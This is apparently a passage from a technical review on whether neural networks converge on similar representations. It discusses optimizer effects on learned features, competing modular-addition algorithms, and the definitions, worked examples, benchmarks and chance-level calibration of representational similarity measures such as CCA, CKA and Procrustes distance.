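| Architecture | Muon | AdamW | Muon minus AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 | +13.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 | +8.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 | −3.4 |
| Average | 80.0 | 74.0 | +6.0 |

A researcher using a one-factor design might start from the transformer with AdamW, which scores 72.1. Changing the optimizer to Muon adds 13.3 points, and changing the architecture to Mamba-2 instead adds 8.0. If the effects simply added, Mamba-2 with Muon would have the highest score, 93.4. It scored 76.7, lower than with either change alone. Muon's average benefit of 6.0 points is also a poor guide, since none of the three architectures shows an effect close to +6.0. Mamba-2 also drops from first among the architectures with AdamW to last with Muon.

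The change of sign is a stronger kind of interaction than the difference between +13.3 and +8.1 because it remains under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. A difference in the size of two positive effects can shrink or vanish on another scale, such as log-odds.

How much to trust the scores depends on how many networks were trained. Fu and colleagues averaged each score over 30 runs, but these appear to be repetitions of the probe, with three random seeds and ten splits of the numbers per seed. They don't state how many networks they trained per cell. *Convergent Evolution (Data)*, a public Hugging Face collection of the models from the data experiments, has ten items for the ten conditions, which suggests one network per condition. The collection doesn't cover the architecture comparison, but one network per cell is the safest assumption there too.

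Suppose, then, that each cell holds one network and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s points. The difference between two cells has a standard deviation of 1.41s, and the difference between two such differences has one of 2s. Each result is significant at the 5% level only if s is small enough:

| Result | Size | Significant if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| Muon helps the transformer | 13.3 | 4.8 |
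| Muon's effect differs between the transformer and Mamba-2 | 16.7 | 4.3 |
| Muon hurts Mamba-2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The evidence for an interaction is therefore much stronger than for a change of sign. If s were 3 points, an experimenter would need about 13 networks in each of the two Mamba-2 cells to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points.

Two features of the setup also make the results harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues list one learning rate per optimizer for all the architectures and report no retuning, so AdamW's rate may have suited Mamba-2 better than Muon's did. AdamW also trained the embeddings in every run, including the Muon runs, because Muon applied only to the other weight matrices. Since the probe reads the embeddings, Muon could affect the scores only indirectly, through the rest of the network.

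### Training directly on addition

Fu and colleagues then trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition problems, with two seeds for each optimizer. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into blocks of three, so each block of the answer was the sum of two blocks plus a possible carry, mod 1000. Both optimizers produced sharp spikes and nearly perfect scores for mod 2, 5 and 10.

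In the other version, all numbers and sums were below 1,000, so each was a single token. This task doesn't require remainders, because the sums are the same mod 1000 or mod 1111. The representations varied with optimizer and seed, and the mod-T scores stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained from one seed first memorized the training examples, then began to solve new ones after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The model trained from the other seed never did better than chance on new problems. One such disagreement is enough to refute a claim that the result is the same for every seed, but two seeds per optimizer are too few to show the optimizer's effect.

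Fu and colleagues trained on six-digit addition with two tokenizers to check that the tokenizer, not the length of the numbers, caused the periodic representation. Only the tokenizer that split the numbers into blocks produced it. The number base also mattered. Base 10 gave readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 for 3, 5 and 15, but base 16 gave none. They suggest that a network benefits from splitting a problem into smaller ones with no common factor, which is possible for 10 (2 and 5) but not for 16. The base 16 result is hard to reconcile with their other explanation, that an output defined mod 1000 pushes the embeddings toward periods that divide 1000. By the same reasoning, an output defined mod 16 should push them toward periods of 2, 4 and 8.

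### What else the optimizer changes

Other recent experiments also find that different optimizers produce different representations, and most of these experiments tuned each optimizer separately. Ruan and colleagues trained two image classifiers (the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-S) and two GPT-2-style language models with 124 and 354 million parameters, using three seeds for each. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions a representation uses. It equals exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ is direction i's share of the sum of squared singular values. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4.

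| Effective rank, averaged over layers | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 11.12 | not trained | 16.00 |

They also measured the margin by which a probe scored the right class above the highest-scoring wrong one. In the last layer of ViT-S, this margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. Networks trained with Muon were the most robust on average to noise or typing errors in the inputs. SGD did better than Adam on the convolutional network but worse on the image transformer, so the direction of an optimizer's effect again depends on the architecture.

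At least two things other than a lasting difference in features could explain the effective-rank gap. The definition of effective rank doesn't subtract the average activation, so a value as low as 1.86 could mean that one direction shared by nearly all inputs dominates the layer. The Muon networks may also have been further along in training, since Ruan and colleagues matched the training budget and cite evidence that Muon trains nearly twice as fast as its rivals. For a one-layer classifier with a particular kind of data, they do prove that Muon has a larger margin than Adam when both reach the same loss.

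A higher effective rank is not always better. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, start from networks with only linear layers, where ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then the weaker ones in turn. A simplified Muon learns all of them at once. They then built tasks in which this order matters:

- In a routing task, seven input sources and seven output domains all shared one underlying rule, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD learned the shared rule and gave correct answers for the rest. The simplified Muon also fitted the training pairs perfectly, but failed on most of the others. Its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank than SGD's, which was close to the four dimensions the rule needs.
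- In a counting task, a two-layer transformer continued sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as 2, while the one trained with full Muon did poorly.
- In an image task, each picture of a handwritten digit also had a bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. With a faint pixel, SGD relied more on the digit itself and did better when the pixel was absent. With a brighter pixel, Muon did better.

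In the image task, the optimizer's effect depends on the data. A researcher who tested only one brightness would have drawn a general conclusion about the optimizers that results at the other brightness contradict.

The effect on rank can also be the opposite. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. They used SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights affect one another, and tuned each one separately. In each of ten trials, all three optimizers started from the same weights, which removes one source of chance from the comparison. The Shampoo networks forgot less of the earlier tasks and had a lower effective rank. Without its running averages, Shampoo makes the same update as Muon, which is the gradient matrix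 with all its nonzero singular values set to 1, yet Ruan and colleagues found a higher rank with Muon. Both experiments show that the optimizer matters, but they differ in architecture, task and stopping rule, and together they show that this kind of optimizer does not always raise the rank.

### The same answers by different algorithms?

In the experiments above, the networks often differed in how well they did a task. Modular addition, the clock-face sum described earlier, is the best-known case of networks reaching the same correct answers by what appear to be different algorithms. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which the embeddings of the numbers settled into a circle. Researchers agree on this part of the solution, but not on how the network gets from two points on the circle to their sum.

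Zhong and colleagues attributed the difference to architecture. Trainable attention can do the multiplication that their Clock algorithm requires, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The midpoint in the Pizza algorithm has the coordinates

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint is at half the angle of the sum, so a later layer has to double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this doubling by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input. This shows what the layer computes but not how its weights compute it, so the evidence for two distinct mechanisms was incomplete at this step.

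Also in 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for a wider family of tasks that includes modular addition and the composition of permutations (reorderings of a list). According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, their networks represented each element as a linear operation and combined two elements by applying one operation after the other. Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism based on cosets, which are sets of elements that are equivalent for part of the calculation. The search for one algorithm therefore seemed to have failed both across tasks and within modular addition.

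*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that both can be reconciled through an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 9 = 5. A calculator could find this by working out that the answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4, since 5 is the only hour that fits both. Each remainder picks out a coset, such as 2, 5, 8 and 11. A modulus like 59 is prime and has no such exact groups, so each unit instead responds to numbers that lie close together on a circle of some frequency. Several frequencies together leave only one answer with a high score. If the network has m frequencies f₁, …, fₘ, the score of a candidate c is

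Σ cos(2πfᵢ(c − a − b)/n),

which equals m for the right answer. By the bound proved there, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough for n = 59 to give the right answer a lead of at least m/10 with 90% probability. For n = 5,900, nine are enough.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found the same disc in Clock and Pizza networks, also prove when the disc should appear. They model each unit's input as one wave in a plus one wave in b, each with its own starting point, or phase. The units' joint activity forms a disc if the two phases are equal in every unit, and a torus if they are independent. The Clock formula cannot arise in either case, and they conclude that networks do not learn it in practice.

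Some of this agreement comes from the architecture. A network that adds the two embeddings before its first hidden layer applies the same weights to both numbers, so the two waves in a unit must have the same phase. If the units respond in waves, the disc follows from this architecture and is only weak evidence that training converged. Trainable attention does not force equal phases, so the disc in the Clock networks is more informative. However, the match is only in the first hidden layer, and the outputs of Zhong and colleagues' two networks depend on a − b to different degrees. The two later papers also share their lead authors, so they do not independently confirm each other.

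According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency, which is 29 for n = 59. Adding a second hidden layer or learned embeddings sharply reduces the number, which then grows only with the logarithm of n. These networks all use waves and fit the proposed algorithm, but the number of frequencies depends on depth and on how the network receives its inputs.

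## How similarity between representations is measured

A similarity measure takes the representation matrices of two networks, recorded on the same inputs, and returns a single number. Klabunde and colleagues describe more than thirty such measures in their survey. Two of them can give opposite results for the same pair of networks, because they are invariant to different changes of coordinates.

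### Ignored transformations as a definition of "the same"

A similarity measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either representation never changes the score. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that a measure should be invariant to exactly the transformations the researcher considers irrelevant. For example, invariance to rotation would be a mistake for word embeddings built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright.

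The transformations that matter include reordering of units, rotations (which here include reflections and reorderings), and invertible linear maps, which, unlike rotations, can stretch some directions more than others. Two simpler ones are overall scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number, and shifts, which add a constant to each unit. Most measures remove shifts by centering, which means subtracting each unit's average over the inputs.

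### Two networks and four inputs

Suppose two networks each have a layer of two units, and the inputs are photographs of a cat by day, a cat at night, a car by day and a car at night. The pattern u = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 separates cats from cars, and v = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 separates day from night. The patterns are orthogonal, and each has length 1 and average 0. Network X has columns 3u and v, and network Y has columns u and 3v.

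| Input | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cat, day | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| 2. Cat, night | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| 3. Car, day | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| 4. Car, night | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

Networks X and Y represent the same two distinctions but give them opposite emphasis. In X, the two cats are 1 apart, and the cat and the car by day are 3 apart. In Y, these distances are swapped.

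### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all weights a and b.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a linear combination of units in each of two layers such that the two combinations are as correlated as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has as many pairs as the narrower layer has units. The usual score is the average of the correlations ρᵢ. In practice, a program computes orthonormal bases Q_X and Q_Y for the columns of the two centered activation matrices, and the correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y.

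In the example, u and v are a basis for both networks, so both correlations are 1. A linear readout can therefore recover exactly the same information from either layer, but the correlations don't measure how prominent that information is.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same similarity score if either representation is transformed by an invertible linear map. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argued for this invariance because a layer's output typically goes through another linear step, which could undo the map. They also found that many low-variance directions are mostly noise, and plain CCA gives these directions the same weight as the others. In a layer of 512 units, keeping only the 25 most useful directions gave nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer.

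Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore keeps the main directions of each representation, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations between the two sets of directions. In the example, the larger direction explains 9/10 of the variance in each network. A 99% threshold keeps both directions and gives a score of 1. A 90% threshold keeps only u in X and only v in Y, and gives a score of 0. The 1 means that the two networks contain the same distinctions, and the 0 means that their most prominent distinctions are unrelated. Both are true of these networks, and which one the score reflects depends only on the threshold.

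The result also depends on how the threshold is defined. The formula in the appendix of Raghu and colleagues' paper adds up singular values instead of their squares. The larger direction then counts for 3/4 of the total, so a 90% threshold would keep both directions and give a similarity of 1.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cutoff with weights. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical pattern in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the activation of unit j over the inputs, then

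αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, and the score is Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ.

This projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) also gives 1 in the example, because both correlations are 1. The weights matter when the correlations differ. Suppose Y had the columns u and 3w, where w = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 is orthogonal to both u and v. The correlations would be 1 and 0, with a plain average of 0.5. PWCCA would give 0.75 with weights from X, where the shared pattern u is prominent, and 0.25 with weights from Y, where it is faint. A researcher therefore has to report which network the weights came from.

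Morcos and colleagues tested both measures on artificial data with a known shared part and added unshared noise. The plain average of the CCA correlations underestimated the shared part, while PWCCA remained largely accurate. They also compared image classifiers trained on correct labels with classifiers that had memorized random labels. Under both plain CCA and PWCCA, the correctly trained networks were more similar to one another in later layers than the memorizing networks were, but only PWCCA showed that their similarity increased in the last two layers.

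PWCCA takes its weights from one of the two networks being compared. Applying an invertible linear map to the other network's representation does not change the score. Applying even a rotation to the representation that supplies the weights can change it, because each weight is a sum of absolute values over that network's units. Reordering the units cannot change this sum, although the survey's table lists PWCCA as sensitive to reordering.

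### Comparing tables of similarity

Another approach avoids matching units altogether. Each network gives a table of how similar every pair of inputs is, and the measure compares the two tables. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. The linear version uses dot products between inputs. With centered columns it equals

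CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, YᵀX has two 3s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 9 + 9 = 18. XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 1 and 9, so the denominator is √82 × √82 = 82. CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22. The networks largely disagree about which inputs are alike, since X groups the photographs by subject and Y groups them by time of day.

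The relation to CCA becomes clear when both are written in terms of principal directions. If pᵢ and qⱼ are the directions of X and Y, with variances proportional to λᵢ and μⱼ, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

Without the weights λᵢ and μⱼ, the numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared canonical correlations. CKA is therefore a form of CCA that gives more weight to directions with more variance, and a few such directions can produce a high score. Kornblith and colleagues examined ten-class image classifiers trained from different seeds and found that the networks shared only about ten dimensions in the 64-unit layer just before the output.

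Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity function. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance. In the example, the median distance is 3, and kernel CKA is 0.91 for a fraction of 0.2, 0.38 for 0.4 and 0.23 for 0.8. With a small σ, the tables look alike because in both networks each input is similar to almost nothing but itself. With a large σ, the score approaches that of linear CKA.

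Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues developed in neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. The researcher chooses the distance measure and the type of correlation. With Euclidean distances, the example gives 0.5 for Spearman's correlation, which uses only ranks, and −0.38 for Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves. The signs differ because the distances are 1, 3 and 3.16, and ranking them treats the step from 3 to 3.16 as equal to the step from 1 to 3.

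RSA and CKA are closely related. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies a distance built from the same quantities as CKA. It notes that this distance is equivalent to a form of RSA that uses squared Euclidean distances and centers the rows and columns of each distance table before comparing the tables. In the example, the cosine between the two centered tables is again 0.22.

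### Aligning the points directly

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the points remain after the best possible rotation Q:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*),

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. In the example this is √(10 + 10 − 12), or about 2.83, on a scale from 0 to 4.47 for representations of this size. The best rotation is no rotation at all. A quarter turn would lay the four points of X exactly on the four points of Y, but each photograph would land on a different photograph's point. The measure penalizes this because it compares the representations input by input.

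As defined, Procrustes distance changes when the representations are shifted or rescaled, so researchers often center both matrices and divide them by their norms first. This gives 0.89 in the example, on a scale from 0 to 1.41. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, which is useful for grouping many networks. If network A is within 1 of B, and B is within 1 of C, then A is within 2 of C.

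### Counting shared neighbors

The mutual nearest-neighbor score uses only the order of the distances. For each input i, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share they have in common:

m = (1/N) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

In the example, the score is 0 for k = 1, because the nearest neighbor of the cat by day is the other cat in X but the car by day in Y. For k = 2 the score is 1, because those two photographs are its two nearest neighbors in both networks. This perfect score is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because unrelated representations score k/(N − 1) on average, which here is 2/3, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

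*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used this score to argue that models of images and of text become more alike as they improve. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), k was 10 in those experiments. The highest score was 0.16, so on average the models shared 1.6 of the 10 neighbors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* leaves open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

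The score ignores any change that leaves each input's k nearest neighbors the same, even if it distorts the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a proof that, if no two distances from the same input are equal, two representations score 1 at every k if and only if sorting the other inputs by distance from any given input produces the same order in both. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method with almost the same name. It defines mutual nearest neighbors as pairs of points from two spaces that are each among the other's closest points, which requires measuring distances between points in different spaces.

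### Choosing among the definitions

| Measure | Ignores | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | Shifts and all invertible linear maps | 1 |
| SVCCA | Shifts, rotations and overall scaling, and other linear maps if the kept directions stay the same | 1 with both directions, 0 with one |
| PWCCA, weights from X | Shifts and overall scaling, reordering of X, all invertible linear maps of Y | 1 |
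| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations and overall scaling | 0.22 |
| RBF kernel CKA, σ tied to the median distance | Shifts, rotations and overall scaling | 0.91 to 0.23, depending on σ |
| RSA, Euclidean distances and ranks | Shifts, rotations, overall scaling, and changes that preserve the order of all distances | 0.5 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotations, plus shifts and overall scaling after normalization | Distance 2.83, or 0.89 normalized |
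| Mutual nearest neighbors, Euclidean distances | Any change that preserves each input's k nearest neighbors | 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 |

The right measure depends on the claim. CCA suits the claim that networks from different seeds contain the same linearly readable information. CKA or Procrustes distance suits the claim that they arrange the inputs in the same geometry. A rise in one measure's score doesn't establish the claims that other measures test, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out.

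Kornblith and colleagues object to similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear maps, for two reasons. When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a map can turn practically any representation into any other. Training is also sensitive to stretching, since gradient descent tends to learn high-variance directions first. In their experiments, networks from different seeds had similar high-variance directions, so a measure that ignores stretching discards something the networks have in common. But rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of paths that training follows, provided the starting weights have no preferred direction.

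ReLU networks are a difficult case for this argument. Suppose X's two units have the activations (3, 3, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), which become 3u and v after centering. We can turn X into Y without changing the network's output if we divide the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 3, triple its outgoing weights, and do the reverse to the second unit. The CKA between the two networks is therefore 0.22, even though they differ only in the scale of their units.

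Making CKA ignore the scale of each unit would not solve this. Kornblith and colleagues note that a measure that ignores both rotations and separate rescaling of units must ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. A researcher must therefore choose between ignoring rotations and ignoring the scale of units, or accept CCA's broad definition of similarity. The case for CKA relies on the observation that training hasn't produced arbitrary rescalings in the setups tested so far.

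A finding is more reliable when measures with different invariances give the same result. Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA and Kornblith and colleagues used CKA, and both groups found that image classifiers trained from different seeds have more similar representations when the networks are wider. Both measures could still be affected by the same error, and Gröger and colleagues show that raw scores can rise with width even for unrelated representations.

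### The layer-matching test

To choose among measures by experiment, a researcher needs cases where the right answer is known. In a simple test of this kind, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they used the measure to find the most similar layer in another, and counted the result as correct if the two layers were in the same position.

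The test was run on two kinds of network. The first was a small convolutional image classifier with nine layers to choose from, where guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The second was a Transformer encoder trained to translate English into German, with 12 sublayers to choose from, where guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Each Transformer sublayer applies either attention or a small feed-forward network, followed by a residual connection.

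| Correct matches (%) | Convolutional network | Transformer, before residual connection | Transformer, after residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
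| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF kernel CKA, fraction 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

Linear regression here measures the share of one layer's variance that a linear fit from the other layer explains. In the convolutional networks, CKA found nearly all the matching layers, while most forms of CCA did no better than guessing. Plain CCA did much worse than guessing, which suggests that it systematically gave certain wrong layers higher scores. This may be because the layers of these networks differ in size, unlike those of the Transformer. CKA without its normalizing denominator found only 22.2% of the matches.

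CKA changed the apparent answer to whether networks trained from different seeds learn similar middle layers. Earlier work with CCA and unit matching had suggested that these layers had little in common, but with CKA, the corresponding layers were consistently the most similar.

The Transformer results are less favorable to CKA. Several forms of CCA beat linear CKA, though every measure did far better than guessing. But the experiment also showed a drawback of CCA's invariance. One step in each sublayer rescales the units separately. CCA ignores such rescaling, so plain CCA scored 85.3% both before and after this step, while linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. The scale of the units contained information about a layer's position that was consistent across seeds.

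The test assumes that, in networks trained from different seeds, layers in the same position have the most similar representations. If one network did in layer 4 what another did in layer 5, a measure that correctly detected this would fail the test. This is awkward for research on universality, because the test assumes part of what the measure is supposed to find out. Passing is also little evidence that the size of a score is meaningful, since the right layer only has to score higher than the wrong ones. Because the architectures are identical, a measure could also pass by detecting effects of a layer's position, such as image resolution, instead of anything the network learned.

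### Benchmarks of many measures

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items). They used six tests, in two groups:

- Two tests use predictions. Networks that differ only in their seed should have less similar representations if their accuracies or individual predictions differ more.
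- Four tests use known differences. In three, networks trained in the same way should resemble one another more than networks trained with a different share of random labels, with more or less reliable shortcuts to the answer, or with more or less altered training data. In the fourth, layers close together in a network should be more similar than layers far apart.

No measure was best for every type of data. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best measure overall for images. It is similar to the mutual nearest-neighbor score, but divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors in the two sets. If two sets of 10 neighbors share 5, the mutual nearest-neighbor score is 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. Procrustes distance with normalized matrices consistently ranked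 in the top half, while SVCCA and RSA did not stand out.

The detailed results vary even more. When ordering layers by distance, PWCCA had a perfect rank correlation of 1.00 on the language model BERT but only 0.11 on the image classifier ResNet18. CKA scored 1.00 at separating ResNet18 networks trained with different shortcuts but 0.38 on the same test with BERT, where no measure exceeded 0.64. Normalization alone could reverse a result. In a graph network, Procrustes similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with agreement in predictions when the matrices had equal norms, and −0.18 when they did not.

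Some of these differences may be noise. As *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains, the prediction tests use 45 pairs of networks per setting, but these pairs come from only ten networks, so they are not independent observations. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, so two networks in the same group may differ internally. Apart from the layer test, they compared only final hidden layers, so their results are a weak guide to which measure works best in middle layers.

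Another benchmark, *Measuring the Measures* (2025), scores measures by how well they separate families of models. Measures that allow less flexible alignment scored higher. But the criterion assumes that models in different families have different representations. If a representation were universal across families, a measure that correctly found it in every family would score low, so this ranking is a poor basis for choosing a measure to test universality.

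The choice of measure may also matter less than the choice of inputs. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), three measures ranked 27 representations similarly and roughly agreed on the gap due to pretraining. Changing the set of conditions compared moved that gap by more than its own size. The four-input example shows how this can happen. If the researcher had used only photographs of cats, the inputs would have differed only in day versus night, and linear CKA would have been 1 instead of 0.22.

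## When similarity scores mislead, and how to correct them

Linear CKA can be 0.8 for two networks that have nothing in common and 0.1 for two that share the same solution. These errors have different causes, so correcting one may not correct the other.

### Chance scores that rise with width

A null baseline is the average score that a measure gives to two unrelated representations. For linear CKA, it grows with width. Let X and Y hold the activations of d units for n inputs, where every entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let K and L be the tables of dot products between inputs in each network. Centering makes little difference here, so

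CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

- Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is about d in both tables. The n diagonal entries add about nd² to the numerator.
- The off-diagonal entries are positive as often as negative and unrelated between the tables, so their products add about zero.
- In the denominator the squares cannot cancel. The diagonal gives about nd², and each of the roughly n² other entries has an average square of d, so the total is about nd(n + d).

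The expected score is therefore about nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d/(n + d). The mutual nearest-neighbor score's baseline, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

| Inputs | CKA, width 128 | CKA, width 4,096 | Nearest-neighbor score, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Gröger and colleagues found the same drift in simulations with bell-shaped and heavier-tailed data. The drift also affects Procrustes distance and persists when the two representations share a real signal.

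*From Plato to Aristotle* gives an exact baseline for any data, including activations in trained networks, which are not independent draws. If a researcher randomly re-pairs the n inputs of the two networks, the average CKA is √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1). P is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It estimates how many directions a representation effectively uses. If both layers have 4,096 units but only ten equally strong directions, each has P = 10, and the baseline with 1,024 inputs is about 0.01, compared with 0.80 for independent draws.

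Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a different explanation of why wider models score higher. They argue that a wide layer has room for feature directions that interfere less with one another, which brings its similarities closer to a structure that all models share. Across 30 models, the directions in learned sparse dictionaries became closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the raw representations did not. Both mechanisms could operate at once. The exact baseline helps separate them because it gives the chance score for a network's actual activations.

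### Searching for the best layer

Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they score every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, and two with 32 and 40 have 1,280. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean in the first case and 3.3 in the second, so deeper networks would look more alike. Neighboring layers resemble each other, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

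With many inputs, differences between the layers' baselines are probably a larger problem than these random fluctuations. For a version of CKA with a baseline of zero, described below, the formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* gives a standard deviation of 0.0014 at 1,024 inputs. Raw CKA baselines can differ between layers by several tenths, so a search for the highest raw score can favor the layers with the highest effective dimension.

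### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct any similarity measure by comparing its score with scores from deliberately mismatched inputs:

1. Compute the observed score s and choose a significance level, usually 5%.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that network A's response to one input is paired with network B's response to another, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times. Their simulations used 200 shuffles.
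3. Sort the 201 scores, including the observed one, and take the 191st smallest as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling preserves each network's width and effective dimension and breaks only the correspondence between inputs. A perfect score remains 1 after calibration. If one pair of networks scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81, and another scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.12, both have a calibrated score of about 0.2.

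When the researcher reports the best layer pair, every shuffle has to repeat the search. For each shuffle, the program applies the same reordering to all layers of network B, scores every pair again, and keeps the maximum. The threshold comes from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the result in simulations with up to 128 layers.

On unrelated synthetic data, the procedure reported a relationship in at most 5% of cases, as intended. This guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable. If the inputs include ten photographs of each object, an ordinary shuffle also breaks up these groups, so the researcher needs a restricted shuffle that preserves them.

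### Debiased CKA and centered kernel distance

In the derivation above, the whole chance score came from the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and replaces each of the three sums in CKA with

H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where kᵢ and lᵢ are the row totals. The last two terms in the brackets do the centering. The baseline is then exactly zero at any width, without any shuffling.

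Debiased CKA has an error in the other direction when the recorded units are a sample from a larger population. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then reads too low, by a factor of about

1/√((1 + (γ_X − 1)/Q_X)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/Q_Y)),

where Q is the number of recorded units and γ is the effective dimension of the full population. With 200 units from each of two populations of dimension 300, a true similarity of 1 would come out as 0.40. This matters most in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only a few neurons. In an artificial network the researcher can record every unit, so the error arises only if the claim concerns a hypothetical, much wider layer.

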